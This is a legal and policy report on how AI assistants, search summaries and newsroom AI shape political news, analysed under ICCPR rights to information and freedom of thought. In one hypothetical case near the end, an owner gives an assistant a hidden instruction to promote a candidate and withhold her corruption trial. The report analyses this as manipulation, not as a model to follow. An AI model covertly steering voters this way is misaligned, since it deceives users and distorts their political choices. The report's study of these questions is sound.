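# AI-generated political news and the rights to information and freedom of thought

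## What AI does with political news, and which rights are at issue

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio and video in response to a request. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, generative AI has become an ordinary way to learn about politics. People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about candidates and laws. They also read AI-written summaries above their search results, and news that journalists have condensed with AI. This change involves two groups of rights in international law: the right to seek and receive information, and the rights to think and to hold opinions without interference.

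Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours one September evening going over his ballot for the 2026 midterm elections with ChatGPT. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reproduces parts of the conversation. Johnson usually votes Republican, though not for Make America Great Again candidates, and places himself on the left on immigration. When he raised that issue in the Senate race, ChatGPT listed what the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito, had supported: stronger border enforcement, funding for the immigration and border agencies, the Laken Riley Act (a 2025 law that widened the detention of migrants accused of crimes) and the Trump administration's border policies. It listed nothing for her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson. The explanation was that less detailed material on Anderson's views had been public, and that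 ChatGPT had avoided assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence.

A search engine would once have answered the same question with a page of links, and Johnson would have decided which to open, whom to believe and when to stop. ChatGPT gave him a single paragraph, with four positions for one candidate and a gap for the other. It sensibly did not guess her views from her party label, which would have been worse, but the gap reflects how little was in print about her rather than what she thinks. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026), Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, warned that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. In response, campaign strategists have begun to publish more material in formats that suit chatbots, such as bullet points.

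### Three routes to the reader

Unlike Johnson, who chose to open a chatbot, many people see AI answers without seeking them out, because Google places its AI search summary, the AI Overview, above the ordinary results by default. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked Google what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up from the last election, was known for. An AI Overview appeared for 93.8% of these searches but only 8.1% of searches on topics trending that week, so breaking news still arrived mostly as links. In tests for States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), many of Google's answers to election questions changed in early February 2026 from written summaries to lists of sources.

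AI-generated text also reaches news readers through newsrooms. *Generative AI and Democracy* (Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Council of Europe, describes journalists using generative AI for transcription, summaries, headlines and sometimes entire articles. Readers see the AI text under a newspaper's name, often as a few bullet points above a story that a person reported, and an editor is responsible for that text.

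Parties and candidates use the same tools to draft, translate and personalise their messages. Indian campaigns used live AI translation of speeches, and in Pakistan Imran Khan's campaign cloned his voice so he could address supporters from detention, as Helberger and colleagues recount. Companies set some limits on this use. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans political advertising and mass-produced messaging for or against a candidate, but allows campaigns to use ChatGPT for everyday writing and translation.

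Text produced through one route can also enter another. For example, an assistant may retrieve a campaign page full of AI-drafted bullet points when a voter asks about the race.

### How an answer gets made

An assistant's answer depends first on its training. A language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This rewards likely text, which is often but not always true. The text also ends at some date, and Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) notes that because of this "knowledge cutoff", Claude does not automatically have recent candidate announcements or election results. The mix of sources may also tilt the model politically. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) placed every model it tested in the economically left and socially libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that sorts people on those two axes.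 It attributed this to the dominance of Western online sources in the training text, which is a plausible guess more than a demonstrated cause. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found that the language of the question also changed how models scored on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties.

Developers then train the model further on judgments about which responses are better. Human raters may compare pairs of answers, or the company may write down a set of values and reward responses that fit them, a method Anthropic calls character training. Much of how an assistant handles politics, including its refusals, comes from this stage. Anthropic also adds standing instructions on political neutrality to every conversation in its Claude app. Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles voter in the Inquirer's report, photographed her ballot and asked Claude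 whom to vote for, but it gave no recommendation. When she asked again for links to respected progressive groups and for strategic options, Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass.

Preference training may also add a political lean. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that finished chat models often lean further left than the base models they came from, perhaps because raters apply their own norms or guess at what their employer wants. But part of this apparent shift could come from how the lean is measured. The paper also notes that base models often produce incoherent text or ignore test instructions, which makes any lean they have look smaller than it is.

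An assistant has to search the web to answer questions about recent events, but it does not always do so. When Anthropic tested two of its models on more than 600 prompts about the midterms, they searched the web 92% and 95% of the time, and their other answers relied only on training text. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more search queries and, if memory is on, may draw on stored facts about the user. For example, a vegan in San Francisco who asks for restaurants gets a search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco. A stored fact about someone's party could in principle affect a search about a senator in the same way, though OpenAI's example covers only restaurants.

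Google describes a similar step, "query fan-out", in which the model writes several related searches at once. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, Google says the system might look up the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and how to prevent weeds. This is harmless for a lawn, but the choice of searches matters more if someone asks how to fix the asylum system. One set of searches might be about faster deportation and another about hiring more judges, and the choice between them would shape the answer before the model read any pages.

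Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 test queries in December 2025 and compared the sources behind AI Overviews with the first page of ordinary Google results. On average, only 18% of the combined sources appeared in both. Chance explains a little of this, since two identical runs of the same AI Overview query shared about two thirds of their sources. A different selection is not necessarily worse, and Bing's results differed from Google's even more than the AI Overviews did. Still, Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, among them the New York Times, the BBC, CNN and Reuters, all of which block the crawler through which Google lets sites opt out. The publishers made that decision, but people who ask Gemini about politics get no sign that these sources are missing.

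The system uses some passages from the pages it finds and drops the rest. An AI Overview draws on about nine sources and shows three of them unless the reader clicks for more. States United found no factual errors in answers to voters' questions in early 2026, but ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. Most of those omissions were in answers about Arizona, which had at least nine candidates and filing still open, and the test covered only three states. An omission is harder on readers than a false statement they can look up, because they have no reason to search for a missing name.

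Finally, AI compresses the news, which also involves framing, or choosing and arranging facts so that readers understand an event in one way and not another. For example, if a parliament raised the pension age from 65 to 67, one headline might read "Parliament secures pensions for the next generation" and another "Workers must wait two more years for their pension". Both could be accurate, but the first emphasizes a benefit, while the second emphasizes a burden and names the people who will bear it.

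*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives two summaries of the same BBC story. The human-written one reported that, according to a study, donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. The AI-generated one described the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products and left out the donkey meat. Pastorino and Moosavi had three AI models label summaries from 27 systems as framed or not, then corrected the estimates against 320 expert labels. In political news, about 53% of the human summaries were framed, and nearly all the larger models exceeded that rate. The models tested were of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, which is now old, and the human rate shows that journalists often frame the news too. An AI summary adds a second frame, without a byline, to the journalist's.

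An AI summary can lose the framing of the original article. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) takes a 2002 Kyodo News article that quoted campaign groups criticising the US climate plan, and shows how an AI summary might overlook that moral framing while keeping to the facts. Summaries can also change the tone. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the small, older models tested changed the framing of the source in roughly 15% of summaries, and one did so in 34.5%. A summary can even take a side in its first word. On debate questions, such as whether immigration laws should be reformed, a third of the AI Overviews that Grossman and colleagues collected opened with an affirmative or a negative, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's responses.

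Because chance enters at several of these steps, two neighbours who ask the same question may read different answers. Adding a question mark or writing "what's" for "what is" changed the sources in AI Overviews far more than those in ordinary search results. MIT researchers studying AI answers about elections told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, but that voters should be wary of treating AI as neutral. Outsiders who find a slanted answer can rarely tell which step caused the slant. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out to NPR that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources.

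### The Covenant and the bodies that interpret it

The rights in question come from the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (ICCPR), a treaty that the General Assembly adopted on 16 December 1966 and that entered into force on 23 March 1976. It binds the states that have joined it, of which there are 175 according to the encyclopedia entry *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*. The United States, home to the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, ratified it in 1992, but the companies themselves are not parties. States that join must both respect the rights and ensure them to everyone under their jurisdiction, and much of the legal argument about AI is about how far the second duty applies to the conduct of private firms.

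Two UN institutions do most of the interpreting. The Human Rights Committee, eighteen independent experts elected by the treaty's member states, reviews how those states behave and publishes general comments explaining how it reads particular articles. These comments are authoritative but not binding. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), for instance, covers Article 19. A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert who reports on one right or theme and answers to the Human Rights Council, a separate body made up of 47 states. In October 2025 the Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression and three regional counterparts declared that this freedom must be part of AI from design and training to deployment, as Anzabi's *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression* (2026) recounts.

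Four provisions matter here. Article 18(1) protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Article 19(1) gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference. Article 19(2) protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, through any medium. Article 25 gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs and to vote in genuine elections that express the free will of the voters.

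### Two questions

AI could narrow or distort what people can learn about politics in many of the steps above, but the comparison has to be with what people would otherwise do. Robert Siebelink, a voter in Corona, California, faced 61 candidates for governor, and few people would have read up on all of them. He filled in his ballot with Claude's help in less than half an hour and told the Inquirer that he had never voted so well informed.

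The other question is whether AI interferes with how people form opinions. Batista worries that when assistants select whatever supports a user's existing lean, people come away "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". An answer could influence people this way without containing a false sentence, and this influence is much harder to observe than a missing candidate.

Surveys and traffic records can show who uses these tools and which sources they stop visiting. In audits, researchers give a system set questions or tasks and score its output for errors and slant. Only experiments on readers can show whether the output changes anyone's mind. Evidence of deliberate steering by governments, owners and campaigns comes mostly from reported cases, which show that it happened but seldom how often.

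## The law: the right to seek and receive information

A voter who asks Claude about a ballot measure is using the freedom to seek information, which Article 19(2) of the ICCPR protects across borders. The UN Human Rights Committee's 2011 general comment on Article 19 includes political discourse, journalism, canvassing and internet-based expression in this freedom.

The Committee reads two rights into this paragraph, and they place very different duties on a state. Under the right of access to information, a person can ask a public body for records it holds, and the body must release them or justify its refusal. The right to receive information is much wider, covering whatever people are willing to tell each other in newspapers, on websites or through chatbots, and it mainly requires the state not to interfere.

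### Public records and everything else

In the best-known case on access, *Toktakunov v. Kyrgyzstan* (2011), a legal consultant for a human rights group asked the Kyrgyz authorities how many people the country had sentenced to death, and they refused to say. The Committee found a violation of Article 19(2) because the public had a legitimate interest in the use of the death penalty and Kyrgyzstan had offered no pertinent reason for secrecy. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Human Rights Case Digests* (2012) summarises the decision. A concurring opinion reached the same result by reading Article 19 together with the Article 25 right to take part in public affairs, instead of relying on the word "receive". On that view, citizens can demand information from their government, but it would be hard to use the right against a company that keeps its training data secret.

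A few months after *Toktakunov*, the UN Human Rights Committee listed what states should do to give people access to information: publish government information of public interest without waiting for requests, handle requests on time and at reasonable cost, give reasons for refusals, and allow appeals. These duties can also extend to other entities that carry out public functions. If a ministry ran a chatbot to answer questions about pensions, the chatbot's written instructions would be a ministry record that a journalist could request, but nobody has the same claim to OpenAI's instructions for ChatGPT.

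European law is more limited on access. The Council of Europe points out that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds its member states, does not include the Covenant's word "seek". The European Court of Human Rights long held only that a government may not stop a person from receiving what others "wish or may be willing to impart". It went further in *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016), a case about a Budapest human rights group's request for information, but Media Defence's *The European Court of Human Rights and Access to Information* stresses that the judges still did not recognise a full right of access.

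Writing on AI often confuses the two rights. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, treats AI's invented answers as a risk to "an individual's right to access reliable information". The word "access" comes from the law on public records, where a person who is unjustifiably refused a record has a definite legal claim. "Reliable" adds a condition that appears in neither Article 19(2) nor Article 10. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for an election has misinformed a voter, which may matter a great deal, but it has not withheld a public record. The note is only guidance, and where it sets out Article 10 itself, it keeps to the freedom to receive and impart information. Still, a reader who took the phrase literally would think the law had already settled whether people have a right to reliable information, which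 is one of the hardest questions about AI and news.

### The state as guarantor of pluralism

The right to receive information requires some action from states, because people can only receive what someone is able to publish. In *Aduayom v. Togo* (1996), excerpted in the collection *Access to Information*, the UN Human Rights Committee said that citizens must be free to inform themselves about alternatives to the parties in power. In its general comment, the Committee asked states to take particular care to encourage independent and diverse media, so that media users, including ethnic and linguistic minorities, can receive a wide range of information and ideas. It also said that no state should hold a monopoly over the media, and that states should act against "undue media dominance or concentration by privately controlled media groups" where it may harm the diversity of sources and views.

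The leading European case on this subject is *Informationsverein Lentia and Others v. Austria* (1993). Only the Austrian Broadcasting Corporation could lawfully broadcast radio or television in Austria, and the authorities refused all other applicants, including the owners of Radio Melody, who wanted a local station in Salzburg. According to the Council of Europe's summary, the applicants argued that the rules were designed to give the authorities political control over broadcasting. The Court held that the monopoly violated Article 10 because Austria could have protected the quality and balance of programmes by less drastic means, such as licences with conditions. The Council of Europe's *Background Information* on media pluralism cites the case for the principle that states are the "ultimate guarantors of pluralism".

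In *Lentia* the state was the obstacle, so guaranteeing pluralism meant letting other broadcasters in. With AI, the concern is more often a private company that stands between many publishers and their readers. If a country had forty newspapers with forty owners, but most people read the news through one assistant, a regulator who counted owners would find a healthy press even though most readers would see a single text. The Council of Europe describes makers of AI services as new gatekeepers between the media and the public, but the European Court has not yet ruled on generative AI.

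It is also unclear whether the maker of an assistant is a "media group" as the UN Committee uses the term. The Committee wrote that phrase in 2011 with broadcasters and publishers in mind, although it also told states to take account of new communication technologies, foster the independence of new media and ensure that people have access to them. Its concern for linguistic minorities is easier to apply to assistants. English is overrepresented in training data, and according to the Council of Europe's note, people who speak less widely used languages are less likely to get good information from AI in their own language. A Sami or Romani speaker may therefore have several assistants to choose from and still get poor answers from all of them.

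### Testing a ban on AI summaries

States may never restrict freedom of thought, but they may restrict expression under certain conditions, as Shaheed (2021) notes in *Freedom of thought*, his report as a UN Special Rapporteur. Under Article 19(3), a restriction on the right to receive information must be provided for by law, serve one of the aims listed there, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. The state must prove that the restriction meets these conditions.

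Suppose a parliament passes a law banning AI systems from summarising election news in the sixty days before a national vote, unless the election commission considers the service responsible. Companies that break the law pay a fine.

The ban is in a statute, but the UN Human Rights Committee also requires a law to be precise enough for people to know how to act and not to give officials unfettered discretion. It is unclear whether the ban covers bullet points that a newspaper drafts with AI and an editor checks, or a voter who asks AI to shorten a long article. The word "responsible" would also let the commission exempt whichever services it liked. Careful drafting could fix both problems.

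The government could probably show a legitimate aim too. Article 19(3) allows restrictions to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Accuracy is not on the list, but the rights of others include the right to vote, so the government could argue that it was protecting voters. It could not use the law to protect the president from unflattering summaries. When the Committee found against Kyrgyzstan in a recent case about a national leader's reputation, it called criticism of heads of state a core element of democratic oversight, according to Scoop's *Kyrgyzstan*.

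The ban would almost certainly fail on necessity. A state must show a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat, and choose the least intrusive measure that would work. ChatGPT omitted candidates for governor in Arizona, which is evidence of a problem in one service but does not show that every summary by every service endangers an election. The state could instead publish an official list of candidates and require assistants to link to it, or punish deliberate lies about polling dates. The UN Human Rights Committee regards generic bans on particular sites and systems as incompatible with Article 19(3), and has criticised states for blocking sources of political commentary during election periods.

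The government also could not expect much deference from the Committee. In 1982 the Committee allowed Finland "a certain margin of discretion" over public morals after the Finnish state broadcaster had cut programmes about homosexuality. By 2011 it had rejected the idea that states have a "margin of appreciation" in deciding how far freedom of expression extends.

The government's best precedent is the restriction of opinion polls, since the Committee accepts that a state may restrict polling immediately before a vote to protect the integrity of the election. But a polling blackout removes one kind of content for a short time, while the hypothetical law would remove a way of reading all election news for two months, when it is most useful to people like Robert Siebelink, faced with 61 candidates for governor.

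A narrower law would have a better chance of being upheld. It might require any AI assistant that answers a question about voting to show the official election date and link to the full list of candidates. This would still interfere with what the company publishes, so the state would have to justify it under the same test. But the rule is precise, serves the right to vote and removes no information the reader would otherwise receive.

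### Is there a right to accurate information?

The argument for such a right is that people need information to judge their government, and they cannot do so on invented facts. A right to receive information seems close to worthless if receiving only falsehoods would satisfy it. Article 25 strengthens the argument, because a vote based on a false belief about a candidate is a poor expression of the voter's will.

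Article 19(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects information "of all kinds", with no exception for error, which suggests that the right is not limited to accurate information. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that the Covenant does not allow a general ban on mistaken opinions or incorrect interpretations of past events. It also asks states to consider not penalising untrue statements about public figures that were published in error but without malice. In practice, limiting the right to accurate information would require someone to decide what counts as accurate, and during an election that could be an official who answers to one of the candidates.

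These points mostly protect the speaker, however, and leave some room to protect the reader. A state can spare a newspaper from punishment for an honest mistake and still have a duty to give voters correct official figures. The legal case for accuracy is strongest under the right of access to public records, because an election office that answers a request with made-up turnout figures has not really released the record. The European Court of Human Rights has begun to recognise that accuracy matters in such information. For news, and for AI answers about news, the Covenant supports the more modest claim that states should secure conditions in which readers can catch errors, with independent sources to compare and public records to check them against.

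The rule on honest error is also hard to apply to AI, because it assumes a speaker who could have acted with malice. A language model that invents a quotation is neither honest nor malicious. Any inquiry into fault would have to examine what the company knew about how often its system made such mistakes, and what it did about them.

### Machine output and the people who read it

A language model has no rights under the Covenant, but governments still cannot restrict its output as they please, because Article 19(2) protects people who receive information as well as people who express themselves. The UN Human Rights Committee already applies the Article 19(3) test to restrictions on search engines, which also select and arrange material automatically. A state that blocks ChatGPT therefore has to justify the block under Article 19(3) as a restriction on its users' right to receive information.

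The state could not easily reply that those people still have newspapers. Canada tried a similar argument in *Gauthier v. Canada* (1999), which *Access to Information* also excerpts. The publisher of a small newspaper could not get full access to the press facilities in Parliament, and the government said he lost little because he could follow proceedings through broadcasts. The Committee rejected this argument because information about the democratic process is important. The case concerned a journalist in a public building, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy, but it suggests that a restriction still counts as one when people have another source.

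How strong the protection should be is a separate matter. AI text costs almost nothing to produce, and if every automated post had the full weight of a citizen's speech, a state could hardly act against a network of fake accounts that floods a debate. The Council of Europe says that the question is still unsettled under Article 10 and suggests four things to consider:

- whether a person directs the expression or the system produces it with partial or full autonomy;
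- how developers designed the system, and why;
- what the output takes from the user's prompt and from existing human work;
- how closely the output reflects what the user meant.

On these criteria, a candidate who uses AI to translate her own speech from Hindi into Tamil is close to an ordinary speaker. Google's AI Overview is much further from one, because it appears without a request and in words that no user chose.

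The criteria measure how much human expression a text contains, so they are a poor measure of the reader's interest in it. When Adam Johnson read ChatGPT's paragraph about Shelley Moore Capito, its usefulness to him did not depend on whether any person had meant to write it. His interest lies in what he would lose if the state took the answer away. The reader's interests can also differ from the company's. A ban on summaries harms both, while a rule requiring an assistant to show more of its sources limits the company but gives the reader more information.

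### Can a reader hold a company to the Covenant?

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not bind companies directly, because they are not parties to it. The Human Rights Committee hears individual complaints only against states that have accepted an additional treaty, the Optional Protocol. The United States has not accepted it, so an American voter whose AI assistant left out a candidate could not complain to the Committee about OpenAI or the US government.

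Another reason not to extend the treaty to companies is one of principle. In a separate opinion in the Finnish broadcasting case, Committee member Torkel Opsahl wrote that nobody has a duty under the Covenant to promote publicity for information of all kinds. Editors choose what to run, and he thought it made no sense to ask whether each choice was "provided by law" and necessary, as Article 19(3) would require. If an assistant resembles a newspaper, leaving out a candidate is an editorial decision, even if it is a poor one, and a state that corrects it risks interfering with the press.

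The Covenant partly closes this gap through the state's own duties. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, states must protect people from private acts that would impair their freedom of opinion and expression, though only to the extent that these rights are "amenable to application between private persons or entities". In *Gauthier*, the Committee held Canada responsible for letting a private association, the Parliamentary Press Gallery, decide who could use Parliament's press facilities without any safeguard against arbitrary exclusion. A government that made one company's AI assistant the only way to ask questions about voting would be in much the same position.

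An assistant that people choose for themselves is a harder case, because the state has not given it control of anything public. Canada has accepted the complaints procedure, so a Canadian reader could argue before the Committee that the government had let one company dominate political information. But she would have to show a violation of her own rights, because the Committee does not review laws or policies in the abstract. In the Finnish case, Leo Hertzberg had given an interview about job discrimination against homosexuals for a radio programme that went on air. The Committee held that his personal interest in the subject did not make him a victim.

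A reader who never learned that an assistant had left something out would struggle to prove the omission. She would also have to say what the state should have done, and any rule she proposed for the company would have to pass the Article 19(3) test. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights address companies directly, but they are a standard of conduct, not a treaty under which she could bring a claim.

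## The law: freedom of thought and opinion, and when influence becomes interference

The Covenant allows a state to restrict expression only if the restriction is necessary for one of the legitimate aims it lists, a test that a ban on AI summaries would probably fail. It allows no exceptions to freedom of thought or freedom of opinion, so a state cannot justify interfering with either. These are therefore the strongest rights that a reader of AI-generated news could invoke, but it is difficult to show that an AI summary has interfered with them at all.

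### Thought and opinion

The Covenant covers thought in Article 18(1) and opinion in Article 19(1). According to a 2021 report by Shaheed, then UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, the drafters spent little time on the difference, noting only that the two words were complementary and close in meaning, but not identical. He quotes a clearer distinction from a legal commentary: "thought is a process, while opinion is the result of this process".

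Suppose a voter reads that parliament may raise the pension age. She is thinking when she works out what the change would cost her, remembers her father's bad back and argues with a colleague over lunch. By evening she has formed an opinion, perhaps a temporary one, against the reform. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's 2011 general comment on Article 19, she is free to change that opinion whenever and for whatever reason she chooses.

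If a ministry dismissed an employee for opposing a reform, it would violate her freedom of opinion. If the government instead tampered with how she weighed the reform, it could violate her freedom of thought without punishing her opinion. Worries about AI-generated news are mostly about tampering, since people aren't punished for disagreeing with a chatbot.

Freedom of thought covers much more than religion, although lawyers often shorten Article 18 to "religious freedom". The Committee's 1993 general comment extends freedom of thought to all matters. The European Court of Human Rights has suggested that an intention to vote for a particular party could count as a thought.

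Freedom of thought and freedom of opinion are absolute because the two articles allow limits only on their outward expression. Article 18(3) lets states limit only the freedom to manifest a religion or belief, and Article 19(3) lets them restrict only freedom of expression. Lawyers call the protected inner realm of thought, belief and opinion the *forum internum*. States may not suspend Article 18 even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Article 19 is not on the Covenant's list of rights that states can never suspend, but the Committee treats freedom of opinion the same way because suspending it could never be necessary.

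An absolute right cannot be balanced against other interests. A government may restrict opinion polls just before a vote to protect the election, but it could not drug undecided voters to calm a tense campaign, even if doing so kept the peace.

### Why there are almost no rulings

The Committee has hardly ruled on freedom of thought. Shaheed found one possible exception, the case of a South Korean prisoner whom the authorities had pressed to renounce his political beliefs. In two other cases the Committee found a violation of freedom of expression and saw no need to consider freedom of thought. The European Court has also avoided the subject. One legal scholar told Shaheed that freedom of thought was "the only human right without any real application".

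*The right to freedom of thought* (O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons for this neglect. Lawyers have tended to see the right as symbolic, since nobody can observe a violation inside someone else's head. Other rights have also provided much of the protection it could offer. A prisoner whose interrogators break him mentally can complain of torture, and a woman whose messages the police read can complain of a breach of privacy.

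This leaves mainly proposals by experts. Shaheed's report was the first attempt within the UN to set out what the right contains. He consulted lawyers, neuroscientists, technology companies and religious leaders, among others. His categories do not bind states, and he presents them as possible readings of the right.

### What Shaheed thinks the right contains

Shaheed proposes that freedom of thought has four attributes. People must be free not to reveal their thoughts. States must not punish them for their thoughts, including thoughts that officials or machines have only inferred. Nobody may alter people's thoughts in impermissible ways, and states should foster an environment in which people can think freely.

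AI assistants already complicate the freedom not to reveal one's thoughts. Adam Johnson went over his ballot with ChatGPT for hours, and a log of that conversation would reveal more of his reasoning than his completed ballot does. Some scholars would give search histories, diaries and the contents of phones the same absolute protection as thought. Shaheed is wary of this because it would complicate the work of the justice system, and because the right to privacy already protects such records, with exceptions.

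Most complaints about AI-generated news would concern the impermissible alteration of thought, which he divides into coercion, modification and manipulation. Coercion works by force or threat. The UN Human Rights Committee has treated as coercive both threats of violence or criminal punishment and measures that cut people off from schooling, medical care or jobs because of their beliefs. Modification changes thoughts by acting directly on the brain without free and informed consent, for example when doctors force a patient to take psychoactive drugs. Manipulation works through a person's mental processes, without altering brain chemistry, in a way that evades or overrides her own judgment.

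Coercion has the firmest basis in the Covenant, because Article 18(2) forbids it in matters of religion and belief. The drafters reasoned, however, that the word "should not be construed as applying to moral or intellectual persuasion". An AI summary that openly argued for a pension reform would be persuasion under any interpretation.

A summary does not threaten or drug its readers, so a complaint about it would have to rest on manipulation. On that point, Shaheed relies mainly on legal scholarship. A complaint involving children would have somewhat more support, because in 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child urged states to prohibit digital practices, including information filtering, that manipulate or interfere with children's freedom of thought.

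### What official bodies have said about manipulation

The clearest official statement on manipulation in politics concerns voting. *General Comment No. 25*, adopted by the UN Human Rights Committee in 1996, states that voters should be able to form opinions independently, free of violence, threats, compulsion, inducement or "manipulative interference of any kind". The same paragraph rules out "undue influence or coercion of any kind" that may distort the voter's will.

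The phrase "of any kind" is broad, but the rest of the list consists of violence, threats and bribes, and the Committee wrote it long before today's chatbots. The comment also interprets Article 25, which forbids only "unreasonable" restrictions on political rights. A voter who relied on the comment would have a clearer text than Article 18(1) offers, but would lose that article's absolute protection.

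The *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom* of October 2025 comes from the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression and counterparts from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. It accepts that AI can strengthen freedom of opinion by giving people more diverse content, but warns that personalised, interactive persuasion can use people's habits to steer what they see over time. It says AI that undermines "human autonomy or creativity" intrudes on the absolute right to form opinions free from manipulation and from interference without consent.

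Article 19(1) protects the right to hold opinions. Extending it to forming opinions is reasonable, since a right to keep views that someone else had planted would be worth little. Including "creativity" is much harder to defend, because a student who lets ChatGPT write all his essays may become less creative without anyone having violated an absolute right.

*Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from ODIHR, the OSCE's human rights office, repeats Shaheed's factors for identifying manipulation and says that freedom of thought gives nobody "immunity" from other people's thoughts or from everyday persuasion. But it also describes thought as an activity that should proceed unhindered, and cites studies showing that people generally trust machines more than they trust other people. In its view, freedom of thought suffers when people find it harder to check and question what an AI system produces.

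A reader can think less than she might have without anyone manipulating her, for example by accepting a wrong summary because it sounds authoritative. It is then difficult to say who interfered with her. The summary may be hard to check, but so are many things that nobody regards as a violation of freedom of thought, such as a tax code.

### Three cases

Shaheed offers four factors for deciding, case by case, whether an influence is impermissible manipulation: consent, concealment, unequal power and harm. These factors are easier to judge with examples, so three imaginary ones follow.

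- **The slanted summary.** A voter types "pension reform" into a search engine, and an AI summary appears above the links. It describes the reform mostly in the government's terms, because most of the pages the system retrieved repeat a ministry's press release. Nobody at the company intended this or knows about it.
- **The steered assistant.** A businessman who owns an AI assistant wants a particular candidate to become president. He has his engineers add a hidden instruction to mention her achievements first, and her corruption trial only if the user asks about it.
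- **The approved headline.** An AI tool writes "Parliament secures pensions for the next generation" above a newspaper story. An editor checks the headline against the story and approves it.

Shaheed asks whether the person gave free and informed consent to the practice, explicitly or tacitly. The newspaper's reader comes closest to consenting, because she chose the paper and knows that papers write headlines to their own taste. She may not know that AI drafted this one, but she was relying on an editor's judgment, and an editor did exercise it.

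The voter using the search engine did not ask for a summary, though she can scroll past it. She did not agree to the slant, and the company could not have asked her to because it did not know about it. The assistant's users agreed to receive answers from a machine, but their agreement was not informed because nobody told them about the instruction.

Alegre and Shull (2024), in *Freedom of Thought: Reviving and Protecting a Forgotten Human Right*, regard consent as the hardest of the factors. They argue that people cannot sell an absolute right, just as they cannot consent to slavery. Consent may help to show that a practice is not an interference, but it cannot excuse one that clearly is. If the businessman had disclosed his instruction deep in the terms of service, his users' clicking to accept those terms would not have excused him.

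**Concealment.** The test is whether a "reasonable person" would be aware of the intended influence. The businessman fails this test completely. The headline's influence is visible to the reader. She would learn something about the paper's methods from a label saying that AI had drafted the headline, but not what the headline emphasises.

The question does not really fit the slanted summary, because there is no intended influence to conceal. A voter who saw the words "AI-generated" would learn how the text was produced but not which way it leans. Shaheed also asks whether users learn why a system displayed certain content, and the search engine does badly on that point. Alegre and Shull treat concealment as evidence of intent but do not think it should decide the matter. That seems right, since a company can hide much about its system for commercial reasons without trying to change anyone's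 politics.

To assess unequal power, Shaheed looks at whether the stronger party uses its position to promote one narrative and exclude others, and whether the recipient can readily change or appeal what that party does. A national newspaper has more power than any of its readers, but readers can buy another paper or write to the editor. The same headline would be a little more worrying in a town with only one newspaper.

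The search company has far more power, because its summary appears first on millions of screens. It is not using that power to promote the government, though the effect on readers may be the same as if it were. The owner of the assistant uses his power on purpose, and his users cannot appeal against an instruction they don't know about.

Commentators disagree about whether manipulation requires harm. Shaheed sets out the view that harm makes manipulation worse but is not required, and that an influence which undermines rational decision-making may impair freedom of thought even when its aim is good. On that view, the businessman could not defend himself by arguing that his candidate really was the best. Alegre and Shull go further, holding that an attempt can interfere with the right even if it fails. On their view, it would also be no defence that nobody changed their vote.

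Ordinary legislation can be less strict. The EU's AI Act, which ODIHR summarises, bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only when they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Under that rule, someone would have to show at least that the steered assistant was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The headline influences readers in the same way headlines always have. The harm from the slanted summary is probably slight for each voter but possibly large across an electorate, and only experiments on readers can measure it.

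Under these factors, the steered assistant counts as interference and the headline does not. The slanted summary, probably the most common of the three, is harder to classify. The voter did not agree to the slant, could not see it and had no way to contest it, but nobody was trying to influence her. Shaheed gives the factors no fixed weights and says that their importance may change from case to case, so two careful judges could easily disagree about her case.

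If a government had ordered the hidden instruction, the government itself would have violated the right. Since the owner is a private businessman, his users would have to argue that the state had failed to protect them.

### Where to draw the line

No reason can justify interference with freedom of thought, so the whole argument is about what counts as interference.

If the definition covered every influence that people had not agreed to, had not noticed and could not contest, it would include the slanted summary. It would also include some of the everyday influences that Shaheed lists, such as parents coaxing their children to eat well and policymakers using "nudges" to encourage organ donation. A newspaper that had kept the same political slant for a century, more by habit than by plan, would be violating the rights of every reader who had not noticed.

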